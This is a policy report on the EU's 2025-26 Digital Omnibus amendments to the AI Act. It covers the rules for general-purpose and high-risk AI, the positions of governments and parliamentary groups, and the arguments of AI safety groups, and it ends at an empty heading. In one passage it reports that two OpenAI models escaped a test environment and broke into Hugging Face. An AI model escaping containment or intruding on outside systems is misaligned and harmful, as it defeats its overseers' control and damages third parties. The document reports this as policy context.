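Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect, for instance with a watermark or metadata. The Commission kept the duty's start date of 2 August 2026 but proposed giving systems already on the market by then until 2 February 2027 to comply. It reasoned that adding marks to an existing product takes technical work, and that the code of practice on marking was still unfinished.

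Some press coverage made the grace period look like a delay to the model rules. Before the proposal came out, PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology, relayed a Financial Times report that "providers of generative AI models" would get a grace period "to adapt their practices within a reasonable time". The published proposal uses the same phrase about adapting practices, but it refers to providers of generative AI *systems* that are subject to the marking duty. The grace period did not cover the systemic-risk duties.

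The mistake is easy to make because the same company often provides both a model and a system built on it. OpenAI, for example, provides both ChatGPT and its underlying models. The amendment also covers "general-purpose AI systems", which sounds like the Act's term for the models. *Digital Omnibus on AI Proposal*, by the accounting firm BDO Malta, describes the marking duties as distinct from the model providers' duties under Chapter V of the Act.

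Under the proposal, a company that released a new model and an image generator built on it in the EU in March 2026 could have waited until February 2027 to mark the images. Its duties for the model would still have applied from the day of release. If it had launched the generator in September 2026 instead, it would have had to mark the images from the start.

Developers stood to gain more from the Commission's changes to data rules. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, when they need it to find and correct bias. The proposal extended this permission to other systems and to models. A companion proposal on data law, published the same day, went further by letting companies use ordinary personal data to develop AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right for individuals to opt out, according to the law firm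 Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. That would have made large models easier to train without changing developers' safety duties under the AI Act.

### How the high-risk rules fared

The largest change was the delay to the high-risk rules. The European Commission blamed delays in designating national authorities and "a lack of harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements". It feared that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply without those standards.

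The Commission proposed to tie the start of the rules to its confirmation that standards or other guidance were available. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would apply on fixed final dates.

| | High-risk rules | Model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start for new products or models | Sensitive uses: from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Regulated products: from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest | No change: August 2025 |
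| Main duties | Kept, with simpler paperwork for more of the smaller firms | No change |
| Registration or notification | No registration of systems whose providers judge them exempt from the high-risk class | No change to notification above 10^25 FLOP |
| Older products or models | New units of an existing design exempt unless the design changes significantly | No change: August 2027 |
| Supervisor | AI Office replaces national authorities for some systems | No change: AI Office |
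| Technical detail | Start depends on standards or guidance | Code stays voluntary; power to give it general validity removed |

Even for high-risk systems, the Commission mostly proposed to postpone and simplify. The law firm Kennedys found in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal left the substantive obligations for these systems unchanged. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million. Morrison Foerster considered the relief for businesses "modest at best" and objected to the fixed final dates because the standards might be late again.

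### What the leaked drafts and the consultations contained

Several versions of the proposal leaked in the weeks before publication. Agence Europe's *With its ‘Digital Omnibus’, Commission wants to reopen GDPR* describes one dated 31 October and reports that the AI Office would supervise all GPAI models "provided they come from the same supplier". That would have been odd, since the Office already supervised every such model. *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), by the law firm CMS, summarises a leaked draft in which the Office would supervise *systems* whose provider also made the model, as in the final proposal. Agence Europe probably confused models with systems.

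The drafts changed on two relevant points. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. A summary of the leaked texts on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, mentions only a "possible" adjustment of deadlines to allow for late standards and authorities. A later draft postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. The delay thus seems to have been added, or at least made definite, in the last days before publication. The grace period for marking also shrank, from a full year in the leaked draft, according to CMS, to six months in the Commission's proposal.

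None of these accounts mentions a cut or delay to the duties of model providers, and the published proposal gives no sign that the Commission considered one and dropped it. The Commission did not publish a comparison of alternatives, where a rejected option might have appeared. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment.

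Companies had several chances to ask for changes to the model rules during the consultations. Three consultations in spring 2025, on AI, cybersecurity and data, drew 718 responses in total. A call for evidence in the autumn drew 513 more, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey. In its summary, the Commission wrote that respondents broadly agreed on "a simplified application of some of the digital rules". The problems it singled out in the AI Act were the ones it gave as reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. It noted that the model rules already applied, and listed the code of practice among the measures that had made the Act clearer.

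The Commission knew from the chief executives' July letter that they wanted a two-year pause that included the model rules. Someone could also have raised a pause, without leaving a public trace, in the Commission's many private meetings with companies and governments. But the model rules were not an obvious priority even among businesses that wanted more from the proposal. Morrison Foerster listed five main omissions, and only one directly concerned models. The firm wanted the point at which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider to be specified in the Act itself, rather than in the Commission's guidelines. That would have made the model rules clearer without weakening the duties of frontier developers.

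The governments' first questions had a similar focus, and none was about the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission answered them in December with slides on the timetable for high-risk systems, the AI Office's new remit, staff training, sensitive data, test environments and the marking of content, among other subjects.

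## Where parties and governments stood in the 2026 negotiations

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal left the model rules almost untouched. Parliament and the Council could have changed them, and both added subjects the Commission had left out, most prominently a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The final law kept the systemic-risk duties and their dates. No government or party group is known to have publicly demanded in 2026 that those duties be delayed or cut. Negotiators argued mostly about the high-risk rules. The dispute that mattered most to frontier developers was whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise products that these developers build on their own models.

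### How the Council reached its position

Denmark held the Council presidency until the end of 2025 and chose what the governments discussed first. The four questions in its discussion paper of 10 December, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), were all about the timing of the high-risk rules: whether governments supported a delay, how the law should set the new dates, how long the delay should last, and whether sensitive uses and regulated products should have different dates. Denmark wanted a deal before 2 August 2026, when the first of these rules would otherwise have started to apply.

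Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January and circulated its first compromise text late that month. According to *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026), a newsletter from the British industry association techUK, this draft removed the Commission's power to bring forward the start dates for the high-risk rules. It also reduced the AI Office's enforcement powers and returned some control to national authorities.

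The governments replied with 226 pages of comments. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes four main disputes, over sensitive personal data, the dates for high-risk systems, the registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk class, and staff training in AI. The disputed dates concern systems rather than the model rules, although the article mentions obligations for "high-risk AI models", a class that does not exist in the Act.

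Cyprus revised its text twice more, and the Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The day before, the Commission had published draft procedures for investigating and fining model providers, so governments knew when they settled their position that the Commission was preparing to enforce the model rules from August.

### Who should supervise developers' own products

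The Commission had proposed that the AI Office alone should supervise most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. The second Cypriot draft, from February, kept this principle but added exceptions and detail. It left national authorities to supervise AI in regulated products and in the safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and electricity supply.

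The draft set out the AI Office's enforcement powers over these systems in the law itself, whereas the Commission had wanted to define them later in an implementing act. Providers would report serious incidents involving the high-risk ones to the AI Office instead of national authorities. If a company broke the rules, the Office could make it pay the full cost of dealing with the breach.

Twenty-one governments commented on this draft, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compiles their replies. Austria declared its "strong opposition" to letting the AI Office displace the supervisors each country had chosen. If the Office was to act as a market surveillance authority, Austria wanted it to meet the same requirements for independence, impartiality and resources as the national authorities. The Commission had argued in December that these requirements would not apply.

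The Netherlands suggested that national authorities keep their powers over AI used in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. If a frontier developer had sold a tool for assessing asylum applications, built on its own model, the Dutch wording would have let a national authority act against the tool alongside the AI Office. The Office would still have been the only supervisor of the model.

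Spain objected to a different part of the plan, under which the Commission would test some high-risk systems before they went on sale and supervise them afterwards. Spain feared this could seriously weaken the Commission's independence as a supervisor. It wanted the Commission to prove that it met the standards for outside testing bodies, but called this "highly desirable" rather than a red line.

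Estonia argued that under the EU treaties, the law itself must define powers to investigate and punish companies, and lawmakers cannot leave this to the Commission. Germany doubted that the law needed all the new detail on enforcement powers and suggested that a more flexible arrangement might be enough. Poland wanted national authorities to take part whenever enforcement on their territory involved public-sector AI. Sweden supported several of the changes but wanted its authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work.

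These governments were mainly protecting national control over particular uses of AI, especially uses by the state. A government could hold any of these views and still support strict duties for the most capable models. For example, it might trust the AI Office to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but not want that office to oversee its police.

One government proposed a sentence requiring the AI Office to coordinate with EU and national cybersecurity authorities when supervising both AI systems and GPAI models, and to take cybersecurity law into account. This would have added a step to the Office's work without changing what developers had to do.

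### What the larger governments asked for

France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Denmark all took part in these exchanges. None is known to have defended the systemic-risk duties or asked to loosen them during the negotiations.

For France, Germany and Italy this was a marked change from November 2023, when they jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their known requests in 2026 were separate and concerned other parts of the Act:

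- *France* was the only government to explicitly support abolishing the registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk class. It was less keen to deregulate on staff training in AI, which it wanted to remain mainly the responsibility of companies.
- *Germany* suggested giving member states more time to set up their supervisory authorities, besides questioning the detail of the AI Office's powers. It had submitted a position paper in October 2025, before the Commission's proposal, and further comments in January.
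- *Italy* asked to postpone the deadline for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, to December 2027. It argued that authorities could not run them properly without the missing standards and guidelines. The Council adopted this date in its negotiating position, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

It is unclear whether the three governments had accepted the model rules or had only stopped contesting them. They had practical reasons not to reopen the subject. In 2023 they were trying to stop rules that did not yet exist, but by 2026 the duties had applied to new models for months. The governments had also approved the Code of Practice through the AI Board, and Mistral AI had signed it. A government that thought the rules covered too many models could ask the Commission to raise the compute threshold without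 a new law. But France and Germany had both supported the wider campaign to simplify digital rules in November 2025, so their silence on Article 55 is weak evidence that they supported it.

In 2025, Sweden and Poland had each raised the idea of pausing the AI Act. Sweden still wanted lighter rules. It was the only government to support without reservation the Commission's plan to let more companies process sensitive data to correct bias. It also wanted to free providers from documenting why they considered a system exempt from the high-risk class. These changes would have helped many companies that use AI but done little for a frontier developer facing the systemic-risk duties.

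Poland took a stricter line on marking AI-generated content. It opposed giving systems already on the market any extra time, arguing that generative AI was developing so fast that users' right to know what they were looking at should come first. This was one of the few national positions that directly concerned the large developers, many of which sell image or text generators. But it was a position on transparency, and is not evidence that Poland had changed its mind about the model rules.

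Denmark wrote in February that "a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective" of the law. It also wanted the Commission to publish guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. Agence Europe had listed Denmark and Germany among the governments that wanted to keep the "original timetable". For Denmark, this probably meant the final dates in the Commission's proposal, since its own comments supported a delay.

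Spain pressed for the ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, but Finland warned that new prohibitions would complicate the talks and push the law closer to the August deadline. Belgium also wanted the Council's lawyers' opinion on adding the ban. An amendment to the systemic-risk duties would probably have met the same objections about time and had less public support.

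### The committees in Parliament

Parliament gave the proposal to its internal market and civil liberties committees. On 21 January the committees appointed two rapporteurs to draft Parliament's position. Arba Kokalari, from Sweden, belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group. Michael McNamara, from Ireland, belongs to the liberal Renew Europe group.

The rapporteurs' first draft contained only the points they agreed on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. In February several shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate for the other groups, published their own amendments. The committees adopted their joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

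*EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026), a detailed account by the marketing news site PPC Land, lists no amendment in the committee's report that would have delayed or narrowed the systemic-risk duties. The rapporteurs' quoted reasons for postponing the high-risk rules were much the same as the Commission's and did not apply to model providers.

PPC Land mentions one amendment that might have strengthened the duties slightly, by requiring "providers and deployers" of models with systemic risk to document incidents in a "consistent manner". Article 55 already requires this of providers, but not of deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The claim is therefore doubtful, or at least loosely worded. If the committees did adopt the amendment, it had little visible effect, since the law firms A&O Shearman and Matheson do not mention it in their summaries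 of the deal.

In a new recital, the committees also urged the authorities to avoid overlapping or inconsistent enforcement "in order to enable AI innovation in the private and public sector" (European Parliament, 2026). A company could cite this in a dispute with the AI Office. But a recital only guides interpretation, and this one concerns overlap between different laws, so it does not relax any duty on model providers.

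Industry clearly demanded narrower rules. When the proposal came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk, Euronews reported. The drafters of the code's safety chapter had also wanted the threshold raised or replaced. According to PPC Land, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the committees adopted their report, and the final law did not raise it.

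MEPs may have tabled amendments on models that failed, because a committee's report contains only those that win a majority. No such amendment to Article 55 has come to light, and neither has a group statement that singles out the systemic-risk duties. What is known about the groups is uneven:

| Group | Known position on the systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | No group position known. Kokalari's reasons for delay concerned the high-risk rules |
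| Socialists and Democrats (S&D, centre-left) | No group position known in 2026. Brando Benifei, a former lead negotiator, defended a broad reading of the duties in 2025 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | No group position known in 2026. McNamara welcomed the code in 2025 |
| Greens/EFA | No group position known in 2026. Greens joined Benifei's 2025 protest against the draft code |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR, national-conservative) | None known |
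| Patriots for Europe (hard right) | None known |
| The Left | None known |

The 2025 protest is a poor guide to how whole groups would vote, because its signatories were defending a law they had negotiated themselves.

### From the trilogue to the vote of 16 June

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal in the trilogue on 6 and 7 May. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the governments' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May and promised that the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged.

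Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). More than a quarter of the members taking part abstained, compared with about 7 per cent in the committees three months earlier.

The totals do not show how each group voted. The abstentions came from several groups unless the EPP, the only group with more than 174 members, largely abstained on a law that its own rapporteur had negotiated. MEPs had many reasons to withhold support that were unrelated to frontier models. Some may have opposed any delay to the high-risk rules. Others may have wanted more relief for manufacturers, since Parliament had proposed a lighter regime for all the regulated product categories and the deal applied it only to machinery.

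None of these votes therefore measures MEPs' views on the systemic-risk rules. An MEP who wanted stricter duties for frontier developers could vote for the law because it left the existing ones unchanged, and an MEP who disliked those duties could vote for it to postpone the high-risk rules.

The Council's final papers also do not mention the model rules. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains two statements for the minutes, both on other subjects. In one, Belgium made the ban on non-consensual sexual content a condition of its support and regretted the extra time for marking generated content. In the other, the Commission complained about two deadlines in August 2027 for further work on high-risk products.

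### What the final law changed for model providers

The deal differs from the Commission's proposal on several points that affect frontier developers, mostly in their role as providers of AI systems.

| | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties and the dates of the model rules | No change | No change |
| AI Office as sole supervisor of systems | If the same provider made the model and the system | Also if two companies in the same group made them, with more exceptions for national authorities |
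| AI Office's powers over those systems | Commission to define them later | Set out in the law |
| Marking of content by systems on the market before August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias in systems and models | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| Systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
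| High-risk rules for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The reference to company groups closes a gap in the proposal. Without it, a developer might have avoided the AI Office's supervision of a product by training the model in one subsidiary and selling the product through another. The Office also has exclusive powers over a group that uses its own system, but national authorities still supervise the system's other users.

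According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can demand information, carry out inspections, accept binding commitments from a company and impose fines, including periodic penalties while a breach continues. These provisions concern AI systems, while the 2024 Act had already given the Office powers over the models themselves. The Office therefore has substantial powers over both a frontier developer's model and most of the developer's own products.

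The law also requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to the European Parliament's summary. These resources could matter more for the systemic-risk duties than the new powers, because evaluating a frontier model takes scarce expertise. Neither the summary nor A&O Shearman gives a minimum staff size or budget, so the Commission seems to have considerable freedom to decide what is adequate.

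It is less clear what happened to the Commission's proposal to give up its power to make a code of practice for model providers generally valid across the EU. A&O Shearman reports that the Commission will facilitate codes, assess whether they are adequate and write common rules only if they are not. But it reports this in a passage on marking generated content and does not discuss the separate article on codes for models. The 2025 code remains voluntary either way.

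Parliament's committees had already included a ban on non-consensual intimate images in their March report, although A&O Shearman lists it among the provisions that first appeared in the trilogue. The ban covers systems built to produce such images, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A general chatbot or image generator could fall under the second part. The negotiations therefore gave the large developers one new prohibition to comply with, although it is not part of the systemic-risk regime.

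Model developers also gained from the high-risk delay. Article 25 of the Act requires a company that supplies a model for use in someone else's high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical help it will provide. Most of this requirement was already in the 2024 Act, although A&O Shearman presents it as new. The article belongs to the high-risk chapter, so it is delayed with the rest of that chapter. A developer whose model goes into a hiring tool will owe this help only from 2 December 2027.

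For companies with high-risk systems, the most important difference from the proposal is that the rules will apply on fixed dates. The Commission can no longer start them early by declaring that the standards are ready, and they will apply even if the standards are late again. The EU published the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

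## How AI safety groups argued their case in terms of competitiveness

During the omnibus negotiations, the Commission's priority was to help European business, and the groups that most wanted strict duties for frontier developers increasingly argued that these duties would do so. Opponents of the model rules had appealed to competitiveness first. In 2023 the heads of Accor, E.ON and other large companies signed a letter against strict rules for foundation models. The *Open Letter EU AI Act* argued that such rules would harm Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

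### The organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit with staff in Brussels, is probably the richest of these groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth more than $600 million. It publishes a newsletter on the AI Act every two weeks and comments on technical drafts, as in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

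The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank also active in Brussels, and the Centre for Future Generations is a Brussels think tank that studies several emerging technologies. SaferAI and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) are both based in Paris. SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk, and CeSIA combines research with training and public information. CeSIA appears to be small, since its newsletter issue *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* advertised for a head of communications and a head of policy analysis at the same time.

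These organisations claim that the model rules help European business, but none of them represents companies, and few of the businesses concerned have made the same argument.

### Four economic arguments

**Fewer burdens for firms that build on models.** Only the developer can examine a model thoroughly and correct it at the source. If it doesn't, each firm that builds on the model has to repeat the work or accept the risk. Duties on the developer should therefore spare everyone else this burden. CeSIA wrote in its late July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), that the Act imposes nothing on users and that its obligations affect only a handful of frontier providers. That is true of the systemic-risk duties but not of the whole Act, which also has rules for organisations that use high-risk systems.

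The argument fits Article 53 better than Article 55. A firm that sells hiring software would never have tested OpenAI's model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, so Article 55 does not save it that work. It gains more from Article 53, which requires every provider to tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do.

**Trust and adoption.** CeSIA argues that aviation grew because of its safety standards, not in spite of them. The EU's standard for large aeroplanes runs to 1,389 pages. Any single failure that could bring down the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the EU's aviation safety agency sends its own pilots on the test flights.

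The argument that trust encourages adoption supports stricter rules than the EU has. Passengers trust aircraft partly because an outside agency has checked them. CeSIA complains that the Act requires no such check of AI models, although the code's signatories have promised some outside evaluation. CeSIA also observes that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, which makes it hard to argue that a lack of trust is holding adoption back. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a bank than to someone using a chatbot at home, but CeSIA gives no evidence for this.

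In November 2025, CeSIA, Yoshua Bengio and several European research institutes published a plan for countries other than the United States and China to develop advanced AI together. They warned that countries without their own cutting-edge models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* names limited computing power, the loss of talent and scattered data as the main obstacles, and argues that cooperation could make these countries competitive again.

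The Centre for Future Generations made a similar case in its recommendations on preparing Europe for AI. One of their three main headings is building "capacity for competitiveness", and their urgent proposals include both a unified EU capital market and research on AI safety. The Centre argued that Europe needs real research ability to be technically credible, and that this would give Europe more influence over global standards.

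These arguments became more pressing in June 2026, when the American government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for users outside the United States. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which is not one of the safety groups, called this a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

The following month, CeSIA applied the idea of sovereignty directly to the model rules, arguing that the EU's sovereignty includes the ability to enforce its own laws. A regulator that can test models itself also depends less on what foreign developers choose to tell it. But testing does not guarantee European companies access to models. They would lose access if the US government withheld a model, even if the AI Office could evaluate it, or if the AI Office itself ordered a model off the market.

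CeSIA concludes that the Act can't explain why Europe lags behind, because the model rules bind foreign providers too. It adds that the Act did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that the Commission could not impose penalties on model providers before August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, from FLI, also relayed the point that many of the Act's provisions had not yet taken effect.

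This argument is convincing about the past but less so about the future. Companies can change their plans before a rule applies, and the same safety test costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. The argument also depends on enforcement. CeSIA noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, without publishing any safety evaluation. If the Commission supervised only the developers that cooperate, a European company such as Mistral AI could pay for compliance while a foreign competitor ignored the rules.

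### How far the language changed after 2023

FLI offers the clearest comparison because it has argued publicly about the model rules the longest. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the letter, FLI warned of the danger of losing control of machines more capable than people and did not mention European industry.

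A group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) who were writing the AI Act replied in April that they shared some of these concerns but disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements". They accepted that powerful AI needed "significant political attention" and promised rules for it within the Act.

By 2026 FLI had changed its tone in Brussels. In his July article on the Act's history, Uuk did not mention human extinction or a pause. He defended the Act as a law that institutions can adapt to new technology, and said the code of practice can update what the EU expects of developers without amending the law. This argument is more about good regulation than competitiveness, but it also counters the complaint that European rules are rigid and out of date.

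Some of the economic arguments date from before 2024. FLI told the Commission in August 2021 that general-purpose models cut across the Act's categories of use, which was already a reason to put duties on their developers. By late 2023, defenders of binding rules were also warning that the Franco-German-Italian plan for voluntary codes would leave small firms to deal with the risks of models they had not built. The emphasis on sovereignty and Europe's economic position is newer and appears clearly in CeSIA's work from November 2025.

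The groups also continued to warn of catastrophe. In September 2025, CeSIA led the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which demanded international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported that the call's supporters warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. In March 2026, FLI promoted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes a "race to replace" people in their jobs, their relationships and eventually their decisions. The declaration lists economic prosperity among the things at risk, alongside privacy, family and faith.

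Not every group made an economic case to Brussels. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, and its February 2026 *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* is about loss of control, comparing the danger with the odds of a nuclear meltdown. The other groups seem to have added economic arguments for a new audience without changing their minds about the danger.

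### The letter of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, CeSIA, SaferAI and five other European organisations sent Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen an open letter asking the Commission to make full use of its coming powers over models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, signed the letter, as did Brando Benifei and several other MEPs. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, announced that its director, Federico Faroldi, had also signed.

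The signatories wanted the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, they argued that the credibility of the whole regime depended on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that she expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" and wanted the request on record before the first decisions, so that it would not look like after-the-fact criticism.

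Touzet also said that, with so few people working on enforcement, the AI Office should begin by concentrating on the small number of developers with the most capable models. She saw cyber risks as one possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological weapons and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

The letter came before OpenAI disclosed, later in July, that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made the signatories' request look more urgent. Their main concern was whether an unenforced law has any value. CeSIA added the arguments about adoption, innovation and sovereignty when it explained the letter to its own readers.

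### The letter of November 2026

Four months later, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. It sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws or enforce the AI Act. However, national leaders can support the Commission when enforcement becomes politically difficult, or press it to hold back.

Stuart Russell signed again, with other researchers and two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. Van Lanschot belongs to Volt, a small pro-European party that sits with the Greens, and Sieper to a minor German party outside the political groups. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the letter as three requests and a closing argument about business:

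- *Full enforcement:* the Commission should follow up its requests for information with stronger measures where necessary, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market.
- *Verification:* the EU should be able to check developers' claims, for example about the computing power they used and the results of their evaluations. The most demanding duties now rest on what the companies themselves declare.
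- *International oversight:* EU leaders should support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.
- *Benefits for business:* the signatories argue that these measures would also help European companies.

The AI safety groups began with the danger, describing a "seismic shift" in systemic risk during 2026. They cited the ability of Anthropic's Mythos and other new models to carry out cyberattacks, and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computer systems. They raised competitiveness last, to persuade leaders who might otherwise see safety as a cost. Their second request is the most practical. At present the AI Office would struggle to prove that a developer had understated its compute or tested its model badly, and a European company that reported honestly would gain nothing by it.

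On 18 November, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, including the heads of ElevenLabs and DeepL and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also wrote to the same leaders. They asked for a large AI budget and further "binding cuts to red tape" building on the Digital Omnibus, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They don't appear to have mentioned the systemic-risk duties. For them, competitiveness required capital and fewer rules, whereas the safety groups believed it was compatible with stricter enforcement.

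### Digital-rights groups and small technology firms

Digital-rights groups refused to argue in terms of competitiveness. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, had opposed reopening the Act even before the Commission proposed doing so. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) went to Virkkunen and two other commissioners on 9 July 2025, exactly a year before the safety groups' letter on enforcement. When the trilogue was imminent, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* told MEPs and governments that the omnibus was "procedurally deeply flawed" and went far beyond technical changes.

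In June 2026 EDRi and eight other organisations asked MEPs to reject the entire final deal. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) describes how industry first presents safeguards as burdens and then asks for "targeted" simplification, followed by delays, exemptions and weaker oversight. EDRi argued that if companies can reopen rules before they apply, putting a law into practice becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". Any future majority could use the same procedure against other laws.

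The nine groups acknowledged some successes. Providers must still register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk class, a requirement the Commission had wanted to abolish. But the public entries will no longer show in which countries they sell the systems or why they claim the exemption. The groups also blamed the lighter rules for machinery on pressure from industry and the German government. They told politicians not to present "limited damage control as victories".

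Their analysis covers ten topics, but the systemic-risk duties are not among them. The groups were defending people affected by AI in workplaces, policing and public services. They also objected to extending concessions meant for small firms to more companies, because a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its systems can do. The systemic-risk duties largely avoid this problem because they apply to models based on their capabilities.

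The two camps overlapped, however. In November 2025 CeSIA also publicly opposed the omnibus, calling it a dangerous precedent and a weakening of citizens' protection. It pointed out that the Commission could have written temporary common specifications under Article 41 instead of waiting for the late standards. But CeSIA misleadingly described the proposal as a substantial relaxation of the rules for generative AI, when the main changes were to high-risk systems.

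The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, took a position between these camps. Its *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules because most of the standards were late. Yet after the Hugging Face intrusion, the alliance criticised the EU for doing too little about the developers of large models. Soares reported that the alliance called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the intrusion came days before the Commission could fine such companies, and complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

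The Alliance's two positions are consistent. Its members often build on other companies' models, so they can want both more time for their own products and quick action against the model's developer. Their demand for action is better evidence for the safety groups' first argument than anything the groups wrote, because it comes from the firms that are supposed to benefit. But it was a reaction to one incident, not a campaign for Article 55. The silence also ended, as by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's incidents.

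### Objections to the economic case

EDRi's account of how deregulation works suggests an objection to the safety groups' strategy. A group that defends a rule because few companies bear its costs accepts cost as the right test. The high-risk rules do badly on that test because they affect far more companies. The systemic-risk duties could fail it too if more European developers crossed the compute threshold or if a study found that compliance slowed them down.

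The safety groups can reply that correcting a false claim about costs doesn't commit them to treating cost as decisive. Both letters support this reply, since neither relies mainly on economics. CeSIA also opposed the high-risk delay, even though its point about a handful of providers would not have helped there. But the objection has some force when a group relies only on the small number of providers, because that argument explains why the model rules cost little without explaining why the EU needs them.

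Other critics suspect that strict rules protect the leading companies. A large developer can spread the cost of evaluations and security over far more revenue than a challenger can. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also compete with the closed models that companies sell access to. The Next Web reported accusations that Anthropic, which had stayed silent on open-weight models, wanted regulatory protection.

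The design of the duties partly answers this objection. They fall first on the incumbents, and Article 55 places no duties on a start-up well below the frontier. The Next Web itself noted that enforcement would let the Commission demand the access to models that Anthropic had been reluctant to give voluntarily. The objection is stronger for a company such as Mistral, which is large enough to come under the duties but much smaller than its American rivals.

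AI safety groups cannot promise that their proposals are good for every European company, especially those that develop open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argued that these models need specialised governance, partly because users can easily remove the safeguards. It reported that thousands of versions without safeguards were already circulating. These differences in risk are real, but rules that reflect them would still give developers of closed models a commercial advantage.

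### Evidence of influence

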